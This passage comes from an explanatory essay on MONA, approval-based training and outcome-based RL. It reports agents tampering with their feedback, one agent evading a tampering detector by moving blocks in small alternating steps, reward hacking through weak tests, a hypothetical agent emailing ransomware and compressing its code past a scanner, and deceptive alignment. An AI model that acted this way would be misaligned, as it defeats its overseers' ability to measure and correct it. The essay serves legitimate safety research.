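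Multi-step reward hacks have the same structure. If the overseer of the test-writing agent assumes that honest code will follow the tests, one-sided and varied tests get the same score, because honest code passes both. An overseer who instead predicts what the agent itself will do next foresees the hack, and so teaches it. Both overseers can be accurate about the recorded reward.

This limit applies only while the assumed continuation stays fixed. Suppose the overseer of the two-state task notices that the trained agent takes $a$, and scores the next round of training on the assumption that it will keep doing so. "Left" now gets 4.5 and the agent goes left. Alternating between evaluating the current policy and improving on it is called *policy iteration*, and in a finite task it reaches an optimal policy. An overseer who gradually learns what to expect from an agent may therefore move from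 one-step improvement to full RL without anyone deciding to. Someone judging an approval scheme should ask whether and why the overseers' assumptions about later behaviour change during training.

### The same idea in imitation learning

Researchers in *imitation learning*, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations, arrived at the overseer's-own-continuation scheme before MONA. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) criticized methods that train an agent only to agree with the expert, because they treat all disagreements alike. In their example of learning to drive near a cliff, once the car has gone over the edge, the expert just keeps the wheel straight, which is very easy to copy. An agent judged only on agreement may therefore learn to drive off the cliff at once.

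Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), trains instead on the expert's *cost-to-go*, the total cost from a given point onwards if the expert takes over. In the first round, the expert performs the task until a random moment, when the algorithm tries an exploratory action, and the expert then continues to the end. The algorithm records the cost that follows the action. In later rounds, the learner acts until the random moment, tries one action and hands control to the expert. This gives scores for the states that the learner reaches, which the expert might never visit. The learner then trains on all the data collected so far to pick actions with a low expert cost-to-go.

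With enough rounds and data, the learner's total cost over $T$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most $T$ times an average error. That error measures how far the best policy the learner can represent falls short of the best action in each state. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) defines the error relative to the expert, so it can be negative when the learner can beat the expert. The paper accordingly treats AggreVaTe as one approximate step of policy iteration from the expert, which is the relationship in Theorem B.4. AggreVaTe normally measures the cost-to-go by letting the expert finish the task, whereas MONA requires a forecast. Ross and Bagnell also allow the expert to supply the cost-to-go directly.

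They also identify a case in which the expert's cost-to-go is correct but misleading. A short road to the goal runs between two cliffs, and a longer one is safe. The expert takes the short road safely, but no policy available to the learner can stay on it. Suppose arriving is worth 10 by the short road and 8 by the long one, and a crash is worth −100. An overseer who imagines driving the short road themselves scores it at 10, and the learner takes it and crashes. Scores based on the learner's own continuation would be −100 for the short road and 8 for the long one. Approval that assumes optimal driving has the same weakness. Theorem B.4 doesn't cover this case, because it assumes an agent that can take the top-scoring action in every state.

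An older algorithm called SEARN does use the learner's own continuation. According to Ross and Bagnell, people who use SEARN usually substitute the expert's continuation, because running the current policy to get each score can be impractical.

### What an error of ε can cost

Overseers will not predict any continuation exactly. Suppose every score $M(s,a)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value $Q^*(s,a)$. The agent picks an action $\hat a$ because it scores at least as high as the truly best action. The overseer may have overrated $\hat a$ by $\varepsilon$ and underrated the best action by $\varepsilon$, so the choice costs at most $2\varepsilon$. The agent can repeat the mistake at every step, and a mistake $t$ steps ahead shrinks by $\gamma^t$. The total loss is therefore

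$$V^*(s) - V^\pi(s) \;\le\; 2\varepsilon\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) \;=\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) gives the same bound and credits it to a 1994 paper by Singh and Yee. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ as the version for errors in state values. The extra $\gamma$ appears because a score discounts the value of the next state, and any error in it, by one step.

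With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $0.1/0.01 = 10$. If an agent can earn up to 1 per step indefinitely, its best possible return is 100, and a loss of 10 is serious but tolerable. The booking agent can earn only 1 in total, so the bound allows it to lose everything. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* contains a similar calculation, in which a 1% error in value leads to at most a 198% error, and describes the bound as pessimistic but finite. Such a bound guarantees nothing on a task where the agent can lose at most 100%.

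In the booking task, an error of 0.05 can be harmless or ruinous depending on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, "Book" is worth 0.81 and "Menu" 0.66, and errors of up to 0.05 can't reverse the order because the gap is larger than 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the values are 0.98 and 0.96, so an overseer could score "Book" at 0.93 and "Menu" at 1.01 while staying within 0.05 of the truth. The agent would then keep opening the menu and returning to the home page, and never book a table. In general, errors of up to $\varepsilon$ do no harm if the best action beats every alternative by more than $2\varepsilon$ in every state. Long tasks with little discounting often fail this condition, since one wasted step out of hundreds hardly changes the final value.

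The bound is also tight. Sun and colleagues construct an example that amounts to an endless road with two lanes, one free and one costing 1 per step, where the agent can change lanes at every step. The true future cost, counting the current step, is 0 in the free lane and 1 in the toll lane, because the best choice in the toll lane is to leave at once. Suppose an overseer estimates just over 0.5 for the free lane and just under 0.5 for the toll lane. Each estimate is off by about 0.5, and the agent chooses the toll lane forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its total discounted cost is 99, almost exactly the bound. The total is this large because the overseer makes the same mistake at every step. Errors that vary at random from state to state would usually do much less harm, so a systematic error is more worrying than its average size suggests.

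The same argument applies to an overseer who predicts their own continuation. If the scores are within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^\mu$, the agent can do worse than the overseer by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. However, even a perfect forecast of this kind can be far from $Q^*$. The overseer who would take $b$ scored "left" at 0.9 instead of 4.5, a difference of 3.6, without misjudging anything about the task. A reported distance from $Q^*$ therefore combines forecasting error with the effect of the choice of continuation, which the designers may have made deliberately.

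### Errors in approval and errors in reward

Now suppose a developer uses outcome-based RL with a reward that is within $\varepsilon$ of the correct one at every step. For any fixed policy, the errors can accumulate to

$$\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

so a reward error of 0.05 can shift a Q-value by 5 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent ends up with the policy that looks best under the faulty reward. That policy may look better than it is by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and the truly best policy may look worse than it is by the same amount. The loss is at most the sum of the two, $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 again.

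The two bounds have the same formula, but $\varepsilon$ measures a different error in each. A reward error of 0.05 per step can become an error of 5 in long-term value, whereas an approval error of 0.05 becomes an error of at most about 0.1 in the reward that Ngo's formula recovers. An overseer whose approval is within 0.05 of $Q^*$ everywhere has therefore achieved much more than a designer whose reward is within 0.05 of the correct one, because each approval score already accounts for the whole future.

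Suppose "wait" gives no reward and leads back to the same state, while "finish" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If the training system mistakenly logs a reward of 0.05 for each wait, an outcome-based agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ values waiting forever at 5, so it never finishes. With approval, the true scores are 0.99 for waiting and 1 for finishing. If the overseer overrates only "wait" by 0.05, its score rises to 1.04 and the approval-based agent also waits forever. Both agents lose the entire available reward of 1.

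To interpret a claim that an overseer's error is "small", the reader therefore needs to know whether the error is in reward per step or in long-term value, and how it compares with the gaps between the available actions. The bounds also measure only lost return, so they don't show whether small approval errors are safer than small reward errors.

### Looking further ahead

An agent with a poor value estimate can compensate by counting some real rewards before relying on the estimate. On the two-lane road, looking two steps ahead is enough. The agent compares an actual cost of 1 in the toll lane with an actual cost of 0 in the free lane, and the faulty estimate matters only for the step after that. An agent that replans after each step stays in the free lane.

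Sun and colleagues study this trade-off in general. Their algorithm, THOR (Truncated HORizon Policy Search), minimizes the total cost over the next $k$ steps plus an estimated value for the state reached at the end. If the estimate is perfect, $k = 1$ is enough. If it is off by $\varepsilon$, one-step optimization can lose an amount proportional to $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $k$ steps, they show that the loss is at most a multiple of $\gamma^k\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^k)$. This bound shrinks as $k$ grows because the bad estimate enters the calculation once every $k$ steps instead of every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $\varepsilon$ is 99 for one step, about 9.5 for ten steps and about 0.6 for a hundred.

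These numbers depend on the assumption that a single policy is the best $k$-step plan from every state. An agent that plans ten steps, takes one and plans again may not satisfy this assumption. For such an agent, each extra step of exact lookahead multiplies the error in the estimate by $\gamma$, and the one-step argument gives a bound of $2\gamma^k\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $198\varepsilon$ for one step and $181\varepsilon$ for ten. The guaranteed benefit is modest until $k$ approaches a hundred or so, though two steps may be enough on a particular task, as in the road example.

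In experiments on simulated robots, Sun and colleagues fitted a value estimate to an expert's demonstrations and trained agents with different values of $k$, using 25 random seeds per setting. One-step agents did well on average on Mountain Car, a simple task in which a car has to get out of a valley, but they learned very little on the four tasks with continuous controls. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the estimate, since the demonstrations may have covered only a small part of the situations the learner could encounter. Good performance on these four tasks required a $k$ of about 20% to 30% of the task's full length. This result is discouraging for training capable agents myopically on a crude value estimate, although a human overseer can judge unfamiliar situations in ways that a model fitted to demonstrations cannot.

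A related method shortens the horizon by an adjustable amount. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) mixes a value estimate (the heuristic) with the agent's own experience using a coefficient $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the agent solves the original task, and smaller values shorten its horizon and make it rely more on the heuristic. The paper splits the agent's loss exactly into regret and bias. Regret comes from failing to solve the modified task, and is easier to reduce when the horizon is short. Bias comes from having modified the task, and can be large when the heuristic is bad. Farquhar and colleagues call the method formally similar to their own, MONA, but say its purpose is instead to improve exploration and learning. Cheng and colleagues therefore want as little bias as possible, whereas some of the bias in MONA is deliberate,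 because its designers want the agent to pass up rewards that the overseer cannot foresee.

### M-step optimization

Farquhar and colleagues propose the same kind of interpolation for MONA. The agent counts its real rewards over the next $M$ steps and relies on approval for everything later. Indexed so that $M = 1$ gives MONA itself, the quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} \gamma^j\, r^I(s_{i+j},a_{i+j}) \;+\; \gamma^{M-1}\, r^A(s_{i+M-1},a_{i+M-1})\Big]$$

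When $M$ covers the whole episode, the overseer has nothing left to predict and the objective becomes that of ordinary RL. A lower discount factor would also shorten the agent's horizon, but it would reduce the weight of later rewards gradually. An $M$-step horizon keeps near rewards at almost full weight and gives rewards beyond it no weight in the objective for that action. In the MONA paper's gridworld, longer horizons compensated for noisier approval but also brought back reward hacking.

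A larger $M$ does not always mean a higher return, so developers cannot count on trading safety for performance by raising $M$. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which the agent goes up or down from the starting state and then has no further choices. The upper path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the lower path gives −1, 10 and −100. The example includes no approval or discounting.

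| Steps counted | Total for "up" | Total for "down" | Agent's choice | Return over the full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M = 1$ | 1 | −1 | up | 91 |
| $M = 2$ | −9 | 9 | down | −91 |
| $M = 3$ | 91 | −91 | up | 91 |

The one-step agent gets the best possible result by luck, because the path with the better first step also has the better ending. The two-step agent looks further ahead but gets the worst possible result. Optimizing over the full episode always does at least as well as optimizing over any shorter horizon, but extending a short horizon by less than that can lower the return.

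Accurate approval would remove the problem. The overseer would add 90 to the first reward on the upper path and −90 on the lower one, so both the one-step and two-step agents would have totals of 91 and −91. The choice of $M$ matters only to the extent that the approval is wrong or missing.

When the horizon $M$ is greater than 1, rewards outside it can still influence an action indirectly. With $M = 2$, training for the agent's first action counts the reward at step 2 but not the reward at step 3. However, the reward at step 2 depends on what the agent does there, and training for that action does count the reward at step 3. Farquhar and colleagues say the effect of this coupling is hard to predict, though they expect it to be more benign than optimizing the full return directly.

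$M$ also does not strictly limit the length of the reward hacks an agent can learn. Suppose a hack takes three steps and its first step happens to give slightly more reward than the alternative. An agent that optimizes over two steps may take that first step for the small gain, which brings the large reward at the end of the hack within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues therefore cannot prove that myopic optimization rules out any particular class of hacks. They consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search, because plans that look good but lead to bad results are hard to find by chance.

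## What still differs when the best policies coincide

If an overseer scores every action at exactly its optimal Q-value, myopic training and outcome-based RL favour the same action in every state. However, later events can change an action's score only under outcome-based RL. This difference matters when a forecast is wrong, and matters more when the agent can interfere with the scoring. The two methods also need different amounts of experience. It is less clear whether they produce agents that think differently.

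### What the score for a click depends on

Farquhar and colleagues compare the two methods with *causal influence diagrams*. These show the agent's decision, the states of the world, and the quantities that training maximizes (the utility nodes), with an arrow from each item to whatever it directly affects. For the booking agent's first click, the world is the same in both diagrams. The click leads to the page for picking a time, then to the page for confirming, then to the confirmation. The diagrams differ in which scores count towards the first click:

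$$\text{Ordinary RL:}\quad \text{Book} \to \text{time page} \to \text{final page} \to \text{confirmation} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{MONA:}\quad \text{Book} \to \text{time page} \to \text{approval}$$

Under ordinary RL, every reward up to the end of the episode is a utility node. Under MONA, the only utility nodes are the immediate reward and the approval, and neither depends on anything after the current time step.

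An agent has a *control incentive* on something if it could get a higher score by controlling it directly. Everitt and others (2021) test for such incentives by looking for a path of arrows from the decision, through the thing in question, to a utility node. Without such a path, there is no incentive. Farquhar and colleagues apply this test to both diagrams to get Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper. When a MONA agent takes an action, it has a control incentive on the state that the action leads to, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary RL agent has a control incentive on all of them.

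The proof uses only the diagram's arrows, so the theorem holds for absurd approval as well as perfect approval. It fails if the real system has an arrow the diagram omits. For example, if the overseer waits for the restaurant's confirmation before scoring the first click, the confirmation affects the approval, and the agent regains an incentive to control everything in between. Even when the diagram is right, the agent can gain by making the overseer believe that its current action will turn out well, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

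As the earlier result showed, an agent with ideal approval reliably does what leads to a confirmed table, even though under the theorem it has no incentive to bring that confirmation about. The two results are compatible because the overseer's forecast and the actual future have a common cause. The page the agent reaches determines what the overseer predicts and, together with later clicks, what happens. As long as the forecast is right, the action with the best forecast is also the one with the best future.

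Approval and return can differ if something changes the future without changing the page. If the restaurant's server crashes after the first click, the return for "Book" falls from 0.81 to 0, but its approval stays at 0.81. Suppose the home page also has an "Express" button, which triggers a bug that later logs a huge reward, for a return of 4. An overseer who doesn't know about the bug might score "Express" at 0.7. Outcome-based RL then teaches the agent to click "Express", while myopic training still favours "Book". An overseer who foresaw the reward and counted it would score "Express" at 4, and the agent would click it under both methods.

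The missing incentive therefore makes no difference when approval predicts the recorded reward perfectly, so the theorem and the equivalence can both be true. The diagram shows which events affect an approval scheme's score, but not what the overseer foresees.

### When the agent can raise its own scores

The equivalence assumes that the agent cannot alter its scores. Ngo granted that the two methods can diverge sharply if the agent can influence the training setup.

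Suppose the booking agent can also choose "Patch", which makes the logging software record each of the next ten scores 1 too high. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an outcome-based agent does best by patching first, staying on the site, and confirming the table on the tenth step, for a return of about 6.2. Booking honestly gives 0.81. Under myopic training, "Patch" gets only the score for its own step, which the overseer might set at 0.2, so the agent clicks "Book". If the agent patches the software by chance, every later action scores 1 too high, so "Book" still beats "Menu", by 1.81 to 1.66.

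The bonus doesn't change how actions rank within a state, but in outcome-based RL it raises the value of every path to that state, so the agent learns to seek that state out.

Myopic training gives no such protection if the bonus arrives immediately. If patching also adds 1 to that step's score, "Patch" gets 1.2 and beats "Book". The agent then learns to patch wherever it has the option, but training doesn't reward it for seeking out the option. Ngo expected this pattern, with large changes in the outcome-based agent's behaviour and small changes in the myopic agent's.

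Ngo still thought the exception unimportant in practice. If developers take even basic precautions, an agent exploring at random is very unlikely to stumble on a way to rewrite its own training code. He concluded that an agent that did so would have done it on purpose, and that developers should concentrate on preventing that intention. This is a good reason to doubt that myopic training would prevent a first attempt. But outcome-based RL would reinforce a successful attempt, whereas myopic training would not if the benefit came only at later steps. Ngo's argument also applies less well to human raters, whom an agent could manipulate slightly at first and then more as its scores rose. He accepted this, but thought myopic training would have the same problem if its overseer were good enough to train a competitive agent, because that overseer would forecast what the agent would go on to say.

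### Scoring an action the agent didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar, Ngo et al., 2020) proposes a remedy for cases where tampering would raise the agent's reward immediately. It starts from a setup in which the agent describes an action and carries it out only after a supervisor has scored it. The action cannot corrupt its own score, because the score already exists, but a person has to respond at every step.

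Decoupled approval gets a similar effect without the wait. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks for approval of the other, called the query. Training adjusts only the probability of the query. The agent may still tamper with the score, but whether it does so at a given step does not depend on which action the overseer is scoring.

Suppose the agent can choose "work", which the overseer scores at 1, or "tamper", which the overseer scores at 0 but which adds 10 to whatever score the system logs at that step. With ordinary approval, "tamper" gets 10 and "work" gets 1. With decoupled approval, if the agent tampers half the time, queries about "work" get an average of $1 + 5 = 6$ and queries about "tamper" get $0 + 5 = 5$. The average for "work" is 1 higher however often the agent tampers.

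For policy gradients, the general argument takes one line. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the overseer's true score for query $k$, and let $c$ be the amount that tampering adds. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k|s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k|s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k|s)\big]$$

We can separate $c$ from the gradient on the right-hand side because the agent draws the two actions independently. The last factor is 0 because the probabilities always sum to 1. Tampering therefore doesn't change the average update. In ordinary approval training, the query and the action are the same, so this separation fails and the agent learns to tamper.

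This result describes the direction of each update but doesn't guarantee where training a neural network ends up. Uesato and colleagues prove a stronger result for a version based on Q-learning, an algorithm that stores an estimated value for every action in every state. In this version, the differences between the agent's estimates for any two actions converge to the differences between their true approval scores. The algorithm must correct for the agent querying some actions more often than others. Without that correction, it can converge to a policy that tampers.

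Both results assume that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every query in a given state. Some restriction like this is necessary, because no algorithm could learn anything if the agent could overwrite all feedback with a constant. But many realistic kinds of tampering violate this particular assumption. Suppose tampering adds the 10 only when the query is "tamper", as might happen if the agent persuaded a human overseer that tampering was a good idea. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, feedback then averages $10p$ on queries about "tamper" and 1 on queries about "work", so training reinforces tampering once the agent does it more than one time in ten. Uesato and colleagues also assume that the user knows the environment well enough for the approval to lead to the best long-term return.

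Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The system stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. The approval scores came from the Q-function of an agent trained on the true rewards, so approval and outcomes would favour roughly the same policy if the agent could not move the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the logged feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

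| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Outcome-based RL with feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

During training, the agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% is presumably the rate of accidents. Most of the improvement over outcome-based RL came from myopic training on approval, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. Agents with ordinary approval threw the blocks when they came across them on the way to an apple, then went back to collecting. They did not make detours to reach the blocks, which is what the argument about later bonuses would predict.

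The approval scores did not penalize tampering. Uesato and colleagues also tried penalizing it by training a detector on examples of tampering and adding its output to the reward of an outcome-based agent. The agent learned to evade the detector by moving the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered in 84% of episodes.

This is the clearest evidence in the literature discussed here that two methods with nearly the same best policy can produce very different agents, but the experiment was small. Each result averages two training runs, and the tampering rate for outcome-based RL varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. The approval also came from a network trained on uncorrupted rewards, which is a better source of judgement than most overseers would be. Uesato and colleagues caution that myopic training may be enough for some tasks but not others, depending on how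 much the agent can do in a single action.

### How much experience each method needs

Even if nobody can tamper with anything, the agent learns at different speeds under the two methods. In Q-learning on the booking task, the agent updates its estimate for a click from the reward and the estimated value of the next page. If all estimates start at 0 and each new estimate replaces the old one, the first successful booking raises the estimate for confirming to 1, the second raises picking a time to 0.9, and the third raises "Book" to 0.81. Until then, the target for "Book" changes with the agent's other estimates. Accurate approval gives "Book" a score of 0.81 the first time the agent tries it, and that score stays fixed unless the overseer is predicting the current agent's own behaviour.

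The extra noise in observed returns can also slow learning. Suppose that each of the hundred steps after an action randomly changes the return by +1 or −1, giving the return a standard deviation of 10. To detect a true difference of 1 between two actions with reasonable confidence, the agent would need to try each one about 800 times. More episodes eventually average out this noise, but they do not remove a consistent mistake in an overseer's forecasts.

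Accurate approval can also make a task learnable that outcome-based RL would never solve in practice. Suppose a task takes ten clicks, with four buttons on each page, and any wrong click ends the episode with no reward. An agent that clicks at random succeeds about once in a million episodes, and it learns nothing from the outcomes until its first success. With approval for each click, it can find the right button on the first page in a few tries and then do the same on each later page, so it needs at most 40 different scores in total.

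All of this assumes that the overseer already knows the answers. Ngo gives the example of an agent sending an email. In outcome-based RL, the supervisor can give a reward of 0 at first, wait for the reply, and then give a high or low reward, which the algorithm credits to the email. A myopic overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it. The advantage of waiting shrinks as consequences take longer to appear, because a developer who wants ten-year plans cannot wait ten years for feedback under either method.

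The same applies to multi-step reward hacks. If an agent tries each half of a two-step hack 1% of the time, it completes the hack about once in 10,000 episodes. In the test-writing experiment, Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that the models tried multi-step hacks under both methods, so a failure to come across the hack does not explain why the MONA agents behaved differently.

### Myopic training and long-range planning

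Myopic training does not necessarily produce an agent that thinks myopically. An agent trained on accurate approval scores well if it can work out which action has the highest Q-value, and on an unfamiliar website the best way to do that may be to imagine where each click leads. Ngo argued that the same kinds of thinking therefore succeed under both approval-based and outcome-based training. If planning helps an outcome-based agent reach rewarding states, it also helps a myopically trained agent choose the actions that its overseer expects to lead there.

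Rohin Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, agreed with Ngo on this point. He did not consider myopic thinking a major benefit of myopic training. He defended the method by arguing that small errors in approval are less likely than small errors in reward to encourage catastrophic behaviour.

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, cared more about how the agent thinks than about how developers train it. He saw myopic thinking as a solution to *deceptive alignment*, in which an agent behaves well during training in order to pursue a different goal later. In his view, an agent could do well on long tasks by trying, at each step, to give the answer that a wise overseer would give. Abram Demski objected that this makes the word "myopic" nearly meaningless, since an agent could also "myopically" imitate a system that plans far ahead. Hubinger replied that two agents can share a training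 setup and still work differently inside. If the imitated system had an odd habit, an imitator would copy it, while an agent pursuing the reward directly would not.

Hubinger's reply points out that the equivalence leaves open why an agent acts as it does. A best policy specifies only what the agent does in the states that the analysis covers, and the agent's reasons can matter in new situations. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes a way to narrow down these reasons. It says developers should expect an AI system to have motivations whose resulting behaviour causes training to select those motivations. Several quite different motivations can meet this condition.

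Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of fitness-seeker that bear on MONA. A "reward-on-the-episode seeker" pursues high reward for the whole episode, while a "return-on-the-action seeker" pursues only reinforcement of its current action. When training gives a single reward at the end of an episode, as is common for language models, the two behave identically because every action receives the same reinforcement.

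Under MONA, an agent that aims to maximize total approval for the episode can behave differently from one that aims to maximize the score for its current click. On the booking task with accurate approval, the detour through the menu raises the episode's total approval, although "Menu" itself scores less than "Book". The first agent would take the detour, which training would discourage, while the second would book directly, which training would reinforce.

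Redwood Research suggests that developers could use MONA to deliberately create return-on-the-action seekers. Such an agent might be safer, because it could hardly seize power with a single action, and at each action it would have less reason to contribute to a plan that benefits only some of its actions. For deployment, developers could set the approval term to zero and make each action's return equal the reward for the whole episode, so that the agent works towards the final result. This departs from MONA as Farquhar and colleagues define it, and would again give the agent a reason to pursue recorded outcomes, even when the records are wrong. Redwood Research takes little comfort from the difficulty of cooperation between actions and calls the arguments for it very fragile. It also thinks these motivations are less plausible if each action is a single token, the word fragment that a language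 model produces at each step.

There are also arguments that approval could encourage longer-term goals. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode, even if the episodes are short but designed to encourage long-term optimization. MONA closely fits this description of short episodes. Farquhar and colleagues partly counter this by arguing that training should not favour plans the overseer cannot follow, because such plans earn no extra approval and carrying them out probably has drawbacks. But they also warn that a model with a "character" from other parts of its training might pursue reward hacks that RL never encouraged.

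Researchers cannot settle the matter by watching the agent during training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to Redwood Research's account, points out that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it. It adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI system's motivations might change when the system reflects on them. Anders, in a separate analysis, thinks RL-trained models will most likely seek reward within the current episode, but that longer-term motives from before RL could survive if RL selects against them only weakly. Training on an overseer's approval might select against them only weakly, because an agent with such motives scores as well as any other whenever it takes the actions the overseer prefers.

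## Accuracy about recorded reward and accuracy about intended value

An overseer can try to predict either recorded reward or intended value. If the overseer predicts recorded reward, better foresight brings approval closer to outcome-based RL, including its reward hacks. Approval is then safer than outcome-based RL only because of what the overseer fails to foresee. This does not hold when the overseer predicts intended value.

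### Three ways to start a coding task

Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then code, as in the triangle problem, and can start in one of three ways. It can write thorough tests that cover many kinds of triangle, write easy tests that a useless function would pass, or use an unfamiliar test-writing method that works very well for reasons the overseer doesn't understand. The numbers below are invented. They are undiscounted totals for the whole episode, given what the trained agent would do after its first step. The first step earns no immediate reward, so under myopic training the overseer's approval is its entire score.

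| First step | Recorded reward | Intended value | Approval from an overseer with limited foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Easy tests | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar method | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Outcome-based RL on the recorded reward trains the agent to choose the easy tests, which are worth 0.2 to the designers. Myopic training does the same if the overseer forecasts recorded reward perfectly. If the overseer instead forecasts intended value perfectly, the agent learns the unfamiliar method, worth 0.9. The overseer with limited foresight trains the agent to write thorough tests, worth 0.8, which is 0.6 more than the easy-test hack and 0.1 less than the unfamiliar method.

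Average accuracy doesn't explain these results. Scores from the overseer with limited foresight differ from intended value by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, an average of 0.3. A perfect forecast of recorded reward differs slightly less on average, by 0.27, because it matches intended value for all but one action. But it overrates that action by 0.8, enough to rank the worst option first.

Limited foresight alone does not prevent hacking, either. If the same overseer had scored the easy tests a little higher, at 0.75, the agent would have learned the hack.

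### One suspicion, two effects on the score

Suppose the overseer isn't sure whether the agent will exploit easy tests. If the agent writes honest code after them, the result is worth 0.8 on both measures, the same as after thorough tests. If the agent exploits them, the recorded reward is 1.0 and the intended value is 0.2. An overseer who thinks exploitation has probability $q$ should therefore expect

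$$\text{recorded reward} = 0.8 + 0.2q, \qquad \text{intended value} = 0.8 - 0.6q$$

When $q = 0$, easy and thorough tests tie on both recorded reward and intended value. When $q$ is any higher, an overseer who predicts recorded reward rates the easy tests above the thorough ones, while an overseer who predicts intended value rates them below. At $q = 0.5$, the forecasts for the easy tests are 0.9 for recorded reward and 0.5 for intended value. The approval in the table is also 0.5, so the overseer with limited foresight could be someone who cares about intended value and thinks exploitation has a 50% chance of happening.

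If the overseer and the reward function assign the same value to every outcome, approval and outcome-based RL can favour different actions only where the overseer's forecasts are wrong. Any protection against reward hacks then comes from forecasting errors, and shrinks as the overseer improves. But an overseer who disapproves of the hacks they foresee can catch more of them as their forecasts improve.

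The mathematical equivalence holds in both cases, but for different rewards. Perfect forecasts of intended value are the optimal Q-function for a reward that is given at the end of each episode and equals the intended value. Outcome-based RL on that reward would also choose the unfamiliar method. However, the developers only have the reward that their system logs, and myopic training on these forecasts does not optimize that logged reward. Calling accurate approval "outcome-based optimization" is therefore incomplete without specifying who or what judges the outcome.

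### Building the penalty into the reward

Critics answer that a developer who can foresee a hack can also penalize it in the reward function. If the developer subtracts 0.8 whenever the agent writes one-sided tests, the recorded rewards become 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, and outcome-based RL chooses the unfamiliar method. This agent does better than the one trained by the overseer with limited foresight, and nobody had to understand the unfamiliar method in advance. If the overseer and the reward designer are equally able to notice a hack, approval has no advantage in penalizing it.

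Farquhar and colleagues call this remedy "patching", in which developers notice bad behaviour and change the reward function so that the behaviour is no longer rewarded. They consider it usually a reasonable strategy for present systems. It requires that someone can tell the behaviour is bad, that the fix doesn't break the agent, and that developers can switch off and replace the agent, all before serious harm occurs.

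Approval and patching differ most in whether someone has to notice the behaviour first. A fourth option in the table could be an odd procedure that happens to make the scoring program count some failed tests as passed. Its recorded reward is 0.95 and its intended value is 0.1. Nobody has noticed the bug, so the developer has written no penalty for it, and outcome-based RL on the patched reward chooses the procedure. An overseer who doesn't know about the bug sees only an odd procedure with no clear benefit. If they score it at 0.4, as they did the unfamiliar method, thorough tests still score highest.

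A penalty works only on hacks that someone has identified, but an overseer can withhold approval because they see no reason to expect a good result. An overseer who instead gives the benefit of the doubt to anything odd would lose this advantage and teach the agent to use the bug as well.

Penalties can also make a hack harder to detect. Farquhar and colleagues imagine developers training an agent to make money by operating a computer. The agent discovers that it can extort people by emailing them ransomware. A basic scan of outgoing code would probably catch this, even if nobody had anticipated it. But if the developers then use the scan results as a training signal for ordinary RL, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Farquhar and colleagues expect an agent trained with MONA not to learn this. The apple-collecting agent that learned to evade a tampering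 detector is a small real example of the same problem.

### Judging the future by present standards

Proponents also reply that a later outcome cannot corrupt a judgement the overseer has already made. If reviewers wait until the code is finished, they may see only that it passed all ten tests. An overseer who judges the tests beforehand can ask what anyone would learn about a function by testing it on ten isosceles triangles.

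Research on reward tampering also uses the idea of protecting a judgement from the events it evaluates. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) similarly distinguishes intended reward from observed reward. Its main example is a gridworld in which the agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. One setting determines the reward for each diamond and another the reward for each rock, and the agent can switch either setting between −1 and +1 by walking over it. At first the settings wrongly reward rocks instead of diamonds, but the agent can have them corrected by visiting the user.

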